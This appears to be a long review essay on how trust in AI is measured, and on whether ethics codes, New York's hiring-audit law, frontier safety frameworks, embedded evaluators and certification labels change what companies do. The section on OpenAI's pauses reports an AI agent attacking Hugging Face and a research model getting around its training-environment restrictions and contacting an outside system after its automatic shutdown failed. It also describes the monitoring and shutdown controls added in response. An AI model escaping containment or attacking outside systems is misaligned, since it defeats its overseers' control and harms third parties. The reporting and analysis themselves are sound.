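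The wording of the scale could also explain the two factors. All the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes misread or skip negative statements, which can create a second factor where only one attitude exists. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue for separating trust from distrust on theoretical grounds. They also found that trust was more closely related to positive feelings, and distrust to negative ones. People who tend to give high ratings to everything could produce the same pattern, which weakens this evidence. The recommendation to report both scores is still sound, because researchers lose nothing by following it.

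The scale does detect obvious differences in quality. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.6 when it answered correctly and 2.0 when it didn't. But a questionnaire cannot detect a defect its respondents have not noticed, and a recruiter watching a biased hiring tool would see no error as obvious as a brown sky. The viewers also had nothing at stake, whereas most definitions of trust require some vulnerability. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, distinguish trust from confidence on this basis. Someone with little to lose from an error may be confident in a system but unwilling to trust it with an important decision.

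Questionnaires also differ in what they measure as trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, compare 12 scales of 3 to 40 items, and only six of the scales have items on both performance and morality. A fairness principle could change people's opinion of a tool's ethics without changing their opinion of its accuracy, and researchers who used a scale that covers only performance would miss this effect.

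Other items could exaggerate an effect. One scale includes the statement "I understand how the system is supposed to work". If a company publishes a clear explanation of its tool, more people will agree with this statement, and the trust score will rise even if nobody has become more willing to depend on it. Another scale measures whether people feel assured because a reputable institution made the system and it has therefore been through credible regulation. A certification label would raise agreement with that item almost by definition.

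### Single questions

Many surveys ask "Do you trust this system?" A single question is cheap and easy to repeat every year, but people can interpret it differently. One person may answer yes because the system is usually accurate, and another because the company protects personal data. Answers to questions about "AI" in general are even harder to interpret, since the term covers both navigation apps and military drones. Everett and colleagues suggest asking people which AI they trust and what they trust it to do.

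The answer options also affect how a trust score can be interpreted. In a mushroom-identification experiment, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026, *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*) measured trust on a five-point scale from "I distrust the model" (−1) through "I feel ignorant about the model" (0) to "I trust the model" (+1). An average of 0 could come from a group that feels ignorant about the model or from one split evenly between trust and distrust.

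Trust ratings also depend on when people are asked. Freel and colleagues had people watch an AI system classify 14 images and then rate their trust in it. The system made at most one mistake, and the ratings depended on its accuracy, when the mistake came, and how serious it was.

### Advice, delegation, money and usage records

To measure reliance, researchers usually give people advice and record whether they take it. In the standard design, a participant makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two common measures:

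- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions
- Switch fraction = decisions switched to match the advice ÷ decisions where the person and the AI disagreed at first

Agreement can be high even when the advice has no influence. If a recruiter and a hiring tool independently reach the same verdict on 60 of 100 applicants, the agreement fraction is 60% even if the recruiter ignores the tool. The switch fraction avoids this problem by leaving out the cases where they already agreed. When the decision is a number, such as a salary, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. A recruiter who first suggests $50,000, sees advice of $60,000 and settles on $54,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

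All these measures except the agreement fraction require people to make a decision before they see the AI's recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) object in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many workplaces show the recommendation at the start. People who have already decided may also stick to their answer, so a recruiter might rely on the tool more at work than in an experiment.

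Delegation is a stricter test of trust because the person hands over the decision without seeing the AI's answer. In the mushroom experiment, 360 people could classify each of 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous, or leave the decision to the AI. A correct answer earned 15 points and a wrong one lost 10 or 25, depending on the group, and the points affected participants' pay. The researchers chose the mushrooms so that the AI would be right about 16 of them. Even under the harsher penalty, delegating every decision would have earned 140 points, while guessing and getting half right would have lost 100. Yet participants delegated only 35% of the decisions, although most said at the end that they tended to trust the AI. A delegation rate cannot show whether they distrusted the AI at the moment of choice, overrated their own skill, or simply preferred to decide for themselves.

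Researchers can also ask people to stake money. In the trust game from experimental economics, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Some researchers have put an AI in the second player's place, but Everett and colleagues point out that an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does, so it is unclear what the sender is trusting it to do. Investment is a more natural setting, and *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) studied investment behaviour alongside stated trust in automated financial advisers. The amount people invest also depends on how much risk they like to take, so a cautious person may invest little even with an adviser they trust completely.

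Usage records cover real tasks over long periods. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), for example, analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT. But these records rarely show what the user would have decided alone, whether the AI was right, or whether the user had any choice about using it.

### Appropriate reliance

Reliance is useful only when the advice is good. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two ratios that take this into account:

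- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong and switched to correct advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was correct
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right and resisted wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

Researchers need both ratios because a person who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while a person who never changes their mind scores the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

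Suppose a recruiter judges whether each of 100 applicants is qualified, then sees a hiring tool's verdict and makes a final decision. The recruiter's initial judgment and the tool's verdict are both right for 50 applicants and both wrong for 10. Only the tool is right for 30, and only the recruiter is right for 10. The recruiter alone would therefore get 60 right, and the tool alone would get 80. When the two agree, the recruiter keeps the original answer. The recruiter switches in 24 of the 30 cases where only the tool is right, and keeps the original answer in 4 of the 10 cases where only the recruiter is right.

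The company then adds a certification label to the tool. With the label, the recruiter switches to correct advice in 27 cases but resists wrong advice in only 1.

| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 24 of 30 (80%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Switch fraction | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Final decisions that match the tool | 90 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
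| Correct final decisions | 50 + 24 + 4 = 78 | 50 + 27 + 1 = 78 |

The recruiter follows the tool more often but makes the same number of correct decisions, with three fewer mistakes from ignoring good advice and three more from accepting bad advice. A study that measured only agreement or switching could report that the label had worked, but more reliance is not evidence of better-placed trust. The applicants as a group would be worse off if the three new mistakes were rejections of qualified applicants and the three avoided ones were interviews for unqualified people.

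The total number of correct decisions is also an incomplete measure. If the recruiter accepted every verdict, 80 decisions would be correct, two more than before, but the recruiter would be no better at spotting the tool's mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues show that people can rely on an AI to very different degrees and still get the same share of decisions right. When an AI is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, a person can also be right 70% of the time by following all of its advice or only 40% of it. In the second case, the person would override all 30 wrong recommendations in every 100, along with 30 correct ones.

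Schemmer and colleagues set a higher standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. To meet it, the recruiter would need at least 81 correct decisions. A label would achieve this if it raised correct switches to 27 and left the recruiter's 4 refusals unchanged.

Perfect reliance would produce 90 correct decisions but may be impossible. Some of the tool's errors follow a pattern that a recruiter could learn, such as misreading scanned applications, while others are effectively random. If the recruiter had no way to tell the tool's good advice from its bad advice, the best policy would be to follow it every time and get 80 right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people with the best result they could reach by combining their own judgement with the AI's recommendation.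 By that standard, the recruiter might be 2 decisions short of the best achievable result, rather than 12 short of perfect reliance.

Researchers define over-reliance differently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten counted every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who count only cases where the person was right at first. If a recruiter agrees with 16 of a tool's 20 wrong verdicts, the first definition gives a rate of 80%. If the recruiter was right at first in 10 of those 20 cases and gave way in 6, the second gives 60%. Readers who compare rates across studies have to check which definition each study used.

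To calculate the ratios, researchers must also know the right answer in every case. This is easy with mushrooms but much harder with job applicants, because employers may disagree about who is qualified. The AI may also make too few errors to study. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to identify fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was 86% accurate. It would have made only two or three mistakes in a typical set of 16 reviews, so to get enough wrong advice, the researchers chose reviews on which it was wrong half the time. People may behave differently with an AI that is usually right.

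In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used mostly lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Such studies can show how people respond to advice in general, but they are weaker evidence about experienced recruiters or doctors.

### Calibration and the Trustworthiness Assessment Model

Trust is poorly calibrated when people trust a system more than it deserves (overtrust) or less than it deserves (undertrust). Overtrust can lead to over-reliance, but it does not have to. For example, a recruiter who overtrusts a hiring tool might still check every rejection because company policy requires it.

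To measure whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to compare it with the system's quality, ideally by giving people a good version and a bad one and seeing whether their trust changes. A high trust score alone doesn't measure calibration. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) offers the Trustworthiness Assessment Model to explain why trust and quality differ. The model adapts a theory of how people judge one another's personalities.

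The model starts with actual trustworthiness, which depends on how well a system's characteristics meet a person's own standards. Nobody can observe this directly. People instead look for cues, such as accuracy figures, the system's answers or a certificate, and use them to form a judgement, which the model calls perceived trustworthiness. This judgement then influences trust and behaviour. Schlicker and Langer (2021), in an earlier version of the model, identified four things that determine how accurate the judgement is. For a recruiter who wants to know whether the hiring tool wrongly rejects people, they would work as follows:

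- Relevance: the cue has to be connected with the quality in question. The rate of wrongful rejections is highly relevant, and the colour of the interface is not.
- Availability: the recruiter needs access to the cue. If the company keeps its test results secret, they cannot help.
- Detection: the recruiter has to notice it. Few people would find an error rate on page 40 of a technical report.
- Utilisation: the recruiter has to interpret the cue correctly and give it suitable weight. Someone who reads "99.9% accurate" may not realise that 200 wrongful rejections a year could lie behind it.

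A certification label makes signs of trustworthiness easier to notice and understand, but their relevance depends on what the certifier checked. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's processes, so a recruiter would be wrong to treat even a genuine one as proof that a hiring tool is fair.

Cues that have little to do with quality can still be persuasive. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) gives interface design as an example. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) calls such cues prominent but irrelevant. It also separates cues that come from the model or its development, such as performance figures, from external cues, such as the work of an independent body. An external cue can be as good as one from the model or its development if it provides real evidence about the system.

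Under the model, trustworthiness depends partly on each person's standards, so two people can judge the same system correctly and reach different conclusions. A recruiter who mainly wants to save time may find the hiring tool trustworthy, while an applicant who wants a fair hearing may not. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues found such differences in standards when they asked people to assess an AI medical agent. These differences make calibration harder to measure because researchers cannot compare everyone's trust with a single number. They can still measure how trust changes with a particular quality, such as the error rate, but they have to choose which quality to use.

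### The dispute over trusting machines

Calibration only makes sense if people can trust machines, which some philosophers deny. Everett and colleagues explain that these philosophers argue trust depends on the other party's goodwill or ability to honour a commitment. A person may feel betrayed if a friend fails to meet them at the airport, but can only be disappointed if their car breaks down on the way there. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI, as they do on a car, but cannot trust it. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the EU guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

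The objection matters in practice because people who say that a hiring tool betrayed their trust may blame the tool and overlook the company that built it or the employer that chose it. Talk of trustworthy machines could therefore make it easier for companies to avoid responsibility.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her BBC Reith Lectures in 2002 that more trust is a poor aim, because trusting those who do not deserve it is harmful. Her argument applies to machines as much as to people and institutions. Investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, would have been better off trusting him less. An organisation also cannot create trust directly, because other people decide whether to give it. It can, however, be competent, honest and reliable, and give people evidence to judge whether it is.

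O'Neill's argument is persuasive as a guide to what companies should aim for, but the evidence she asks for is often too technical for applicants to assess. They would have to trust an auditor to assess it, and would then need evidence that the auditor is trustworthy.

Everett and colleagues agree that it matters more for AI to be trustworthy than for people to trust it. But they reply to the philosophers that whether a machine can be a proper object of trust is a separate question from whether people treat it as one. In a study they cite, participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. People also apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them. Users' belief that a chatbot is sincere can affect what they do even if a chatbot cannot be sincere, so psychologists have good reason to measure that belief.

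The comparison with the moon is weak evidence that people trust AI as they would trust a friend. People also say they trust a ladder or their brakes, and usually mean only that they expect them to work. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask about honesty and good intentions separately from reliability, but many scales in use don't measure them separately.

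## Whether the documents change what developers and companies do

A fairness principle can make hiring software fairer, and justify the trust people place in it because of the principle, only if it leads somebody to design, test or sell the software differently.

### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading a professional code changes what programmers say they would do. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They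 told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas and, for each, chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. Most came from programmers' posts on an online forum about issues such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions among either the students or the professionals.

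One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The gap between 43% and 38% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the code might have reduced the share willing to cheat by as much as 13 points, or increased it. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what a written code adds to a general appeal. It also did not test participants under pressure from a deadline or an angry manager. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and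 two that found no significant effect.

The experiment is eight years old, and it applies to AI principles only by analogy because the ACM code covers all of computing. It still counts against the idea that showing developers a document is enough to change what they do.

In a side result, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, and those who did may have differed in other ways, but McNamara and colleagues suggest that news of real consequences could influence developers where a code does not. At Volkswagen, engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities, and knowing more about ethics would not have given them the power to stop the project.

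### New York's hiring law

New York City made a fairness principle legally binding with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers who use automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish the audit report and post a notice with the job advertisement.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, searching as a job applicant would. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

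About 95% of the 391 employers had no published audit, but this does not show that they were breaking the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if its score alone decides the outcome, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. An employer with no published audit might use no automated tool, might use one that it considers outside the law, or might be breaking the law, and an applicant looking at its website cannot tell which. The 18 published reports would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the employers had tools that the law covered, but 6% if 300 did.

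The published audits are probably not typical either, since an employer whose tool produced embarrassing figures has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so the hiring company in the earlier example could publish its selection ratio of 0.67, change nothing, and still comply, though other discrimination law would apply to it.

*Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked under New York City's AI hiring law, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to Consumer Reports' *New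 Research*, job seekers could not in practice be expected to find the notices and audits or use them.

None of this shows how many employers changed their tools, which is what matters most to applicants. An employer might have quietly dropped a biased product to avoid auditing it, and a search for published reports would have missed that improvement.

### Grading the frontier frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are easier to find than hiring audits, because most of the leading developers publish theirs. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them, all from companies that published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it decides who is responsible. They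 concluded that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

A fixed list of criteria lets other people repeat the scoring and dispute the weights. But the scores measure only the text of the framework, so a company that wrote a detailed framework and ignored it could outscore a rival with careful engineers and a vague document.

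The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public material and a company survey. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, using their own judgment to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The other five companies received a D or lower. The reviewers complained that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

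This method assesses more than a document's wording. xAI has published a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. xAI received a D, only one step above the D− given to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that have published no framework and whose grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation.

The experts' judgement is hard to check, however. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether the seven experts agreed on a C or were split. Four of the nine companies did not return the survey, so the panel had to judge them on public information. A secretive company with good practices would therefore score badly. The overall grade also includes credit for answering the survey and for endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, neither of which makes a model safer. According to eWeek's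 *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

The index's most damaging finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic, which made the change in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, still received the highest grade of the nine companies.

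### OpenAI's pauses

Within weeks of the index, OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its work. It announced on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The index had described calls for an industry-wide pause as heavily conditional, with no company committing to move first, so OpenAI's published pledges poorly predicted its actions.

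OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, and the second relates to its framework. The first was an incident in July, when one of its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The second was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a Critical threshold, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

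The order of events helps separate the two reasons. OpenAI halted some research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before it had reached a view on Astra. On August 7 it determined under its framework that Astra might have critical abilities. That judgement led directly to OpenAI extending its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, where the existing rule covered only training and evaluation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. A similar judgement led Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

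The two-week pause is harder to attribute to OpenAI's framework. OpenAI might have slowed down after the Hugging Face incident regardless of what the framework contained, and only OpenAI has given a detailed account of its reasons.

A containment failure explains the pause from September 20 to October 1 more simply than a safety framework does. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model got around the restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside system. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, but the automatic shutdown failed and someone had to stop the run by hand. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. A company with no framework would have had good reason to do the same, particularly one already facing a Senate investigation over the Hugging Face attack.

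In a third case, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at its tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. A safety standard may have caused the delay, but the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, when the industry was under pressure over misuse of its models. Outsiders cannot tell how much safety concerns and political pressure each influenced the decision.

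In these months, the framework seems to have had less effect on OpenAI's conduct than the incidents had on the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

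By November 18 OpenAI had made further changes, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes to engineering practice address the faults that the September incident exposed.

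The requirement for a safety case could still bind staff after that incident is forgotten, including people who were not there, which is a good reason to write such requirements down. Its effect depends largely on who can reject the case. In offshore oil or aviation, a regulator can refuse permission to operate. Under the 2025 framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders may accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to overrule the group. If the leaders keep that power over safety cases, they will be judging an argument made by their own employees about a product they want to sell.

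### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models for dangers, could now work inside the company with much the same access as its own employees. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic had supplied six METR employees with company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions.

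Anthropic attributed the arrangement to a commitment it had made in September and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's framework already included commitments to third-party audits, and it received credit for them in the July index. The framework may have helped bring about the arrangement, but a public pledge and an agreement with the government came immediately before it. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

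METR's earlier work for Anthropic gives some idea of what such access can achieve. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence from elsewhere persuaded it. It expected Anthropic to revise the published report in response to the review.

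METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But the evaluators thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider could make this criticism only because Anthropic had set a threshold.

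Readers have limited ways to check METR's work in turn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions, say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and share its main conclusions about risk. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

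Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the report in November. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information, so the committee has to take the evidence on trust. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

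In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has.

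The published reviews suggest that the evaluator was not too friendly to criticise its host, since it called the host's evidence inadequate and suggested that the host had crossed its own warning line. The objection that the evaluator lacks authority is much stronger. A bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, but METR has no such power behind it. If Anthropic disagreed with METR about the threshold, METR could do little more than publish its view.

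### Ethics washing and its critics

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", which means publishing principles to look responsible, or to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary, without changing what they do. Corporate codes of ethics drew the same suspicion before AI. McNamara and colleagues cite two business scholars, Wood and Rimmer, who attributed the codes' popularity to companies' wish to appear ethical, though they also considered codes a useful starting point. Munn makes a similar criticism in calling AI principles "toothless".

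The retreat from pause pledges fits the charge well. A promise made for show should weaken when it becomes burdensome to keep, and the pledges weakened as the models grew more capable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a lasting alternative.

Companies that meant what they wrote could have retreated in the same way, because a developer that sincerely wanted to pause might decide that stopping alone would give the lead to someone less careful. Intentions are hard to establish from outside, but readers may not need to know them to judge whether a promise will hold, since competition can also lead companies to break sincere promises. OpenAI's pauses are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge, that such promises are only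 publicity. The company delayed its own research and spent heavily on monitoring, which is more than good publicity requires, even if embarrassment over the incidents contributed to the decision.

Defenders of public commitments reply that a company's motives matter less once its promise is on record, because outsiders then have a standard to enforce. METR's comment on the early warning threshold is a good example of this. Governments can also build on such promises, and Stelling and colleagues note that emerging legislation already incorporates company frameworks into reporting requirements.

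A standard of this kind is useful only if it is specific enough for a company to violate and the company cannot rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that many standards were not specific enough. OpenAI now has two documents that differ in how freely the company can change what they require. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act, while its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI can revise the *Preparedness Framework* as it sees fit, and is doing so, but a regulator has much more control over the legal duties. Law alone is not always enough, however, since employers in New York could decide for themselves whether the duty there applied to them.

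### When verification misleads

One response to vague promises and redacted reports is technical proof. Researchers have developed cryptographic and statistical methods that would let a company demonstrate a particular claim about its system without revealing the system. These methods seem to offer a way around the conflict between secrecy and accountability that White described.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that such methods can undermine accountability. To make a claim verifiable, researchers have to translate a governance problem into something a computer can check, relying on shared assumptions that few of them have examined. Paris and colleagues argue that these assumptions contain systematic fallacies. A dishonest developer could exploit the resulting loopholes to pass the check, and the public would then wrongly trust the process.

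Suppose the hiring tool's maker produces a valid cryptographic proof that a certain model, run on a certain set of applications, selected the two groups at nearly equal rates. The proof would not establish that the applications were typical, that employers use the same version of the model, or that selection rates were the right thing to compare. If applicants see only the words "mathematically verified", they may trust the tool more than they would after an ordinary promise, even though they have no better reason to.

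The Volkswagen case shows that the danger also exists outside cryptography. Regulators measured the cars' emissions themselves against a numerical limit, and the cars met it during inspections because their software was written to recognise when they were being inspected.

Paris and colleagues describe a vulnerability that makes fraud possible with these methods, but such fraud may be rare in practice. Their argument doesn't justify returning to unverified promises, which are even easier to fake. They call for verification that combines technical and non-technical methods. An evaluator inside the hiring company could check some of what a proof leaves out by asking who chose the test applications and comparing those applications with the ones employers actually receive.

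## Experiments on labels and certificates: what people say they trust

Researchers testing whether ethics principles or safety frameworks raise trust usually show people a certification label, a mark indicating that someone has checked a system against a standard. Few users would read the underlying documents outside an experiment. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* that AI documentation is meant for practitioners and regulators, and that ordinary users often have neither access to it nor the expertise to understand it. For example, a job applicant is unlikely to read the safety case for a hiring tool but might notice a seal beside the "Apply" button.

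These experiments test only how a visible label or certificate affects what people believe about a system. Most of the systems are imaginary, so the results cannot show whether labelled systems deserve more trust.

### When a label is informative

Economists explain the value of labels with signalling theory, which Michael Spence introduced in 1973 to show why employers pay more for workers with educational qualifications. Sellers know more about their products than buyers do, and any seller can claim that its product is good. A label helps the buyer only if it is harder or more expensive to obtain for the seller of a poor product than for the seller of a good one.

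Suppose a label would bring the maker of a hiring tool $100,000 in extra profit, and the audit costs $30,000. A fair tool passes, so its maker applies. The maker of a biased tool would also have to spend $150,000 on repairs to pass, so it doesn't apply. If the certifier instead asks only for $30,000 and a signed promise, both companies will buy the label. Paris and colleagues note that developers racing to release products may be tempted to overstate their commitment to responsible AI, and such a label would make that easy.

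How much a buyer can learn also depends on how many good and bad tools carry the label. If half of all hiring tools are good, the chances are:

| Good tools with the label | Bad tools with the label | Chance that a labelled tool is good | Chance that an unlabelled tool is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |

The second row describes a label that almost anyone can get, so a buyer learns very little from seeing it. The third row describes a new, voluntary label with a strict audit. A tool with this label is very probably good, but a tool without it is almost as likely to be good as one chosen at random, because most companies with good tools have not applied yet.

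Buyers also have to understand the label. In 12 interviews about a real label, Scharowski and colleagues found that people understood some criteria much better than others. Eleven people indicated that the security criterion covered what they had in mind, but only two did so for "fair user interaction", the closest of the label's four criteria to a fairness principle.

### Ratings before and after a label

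The label in those interviews was the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. Auditors check a digital service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Scharowski and colleagues also surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in each system, and their willingness to use it, from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label, were told that both systems had received it, and rated them again.

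Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8 and 5 points, respectively. The increase in willingness was particularly large for hiring, from 36 to 64 among the 66 people who chose it.

The researchers report effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.51, which they describe as small to medium. Each is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of people's initial ratings gives 0.18 to 0.30, which is easier to compare with results from experiments on separate groups.

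The study had no control group that rated the systems twice without hearing about the label in between. Participants could easily guess what the researchers expected, and some may have raised their ratings because they had thought about the scenario for longer. The Swiss Digital Initiative also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the survey of its label, although the researchers report that they designed and analysed the study independently.

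### Labels that list the principles

Comparing separate groups avoids the problem of repeated ratings. In three studies reported in *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) showed some participants an AI system with a label and others the same system without one. The first two studies used MyJob, a fictional system that decides which job applicants a company will interview. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated the system's competence (which the researchers call cognitive trust), its benevolence and integrity (affective trust), and their own intention to use it.

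The first two studies used convenience samples recruited through social media and direct messages, mostly from Germany. The third used a sample that resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and added a music recommender as a low-stakes system. The differences between people who saw a label and people who did not were:

| Study | Participants | Label | Competence | Benevolence and integrity | Intention to use |
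|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
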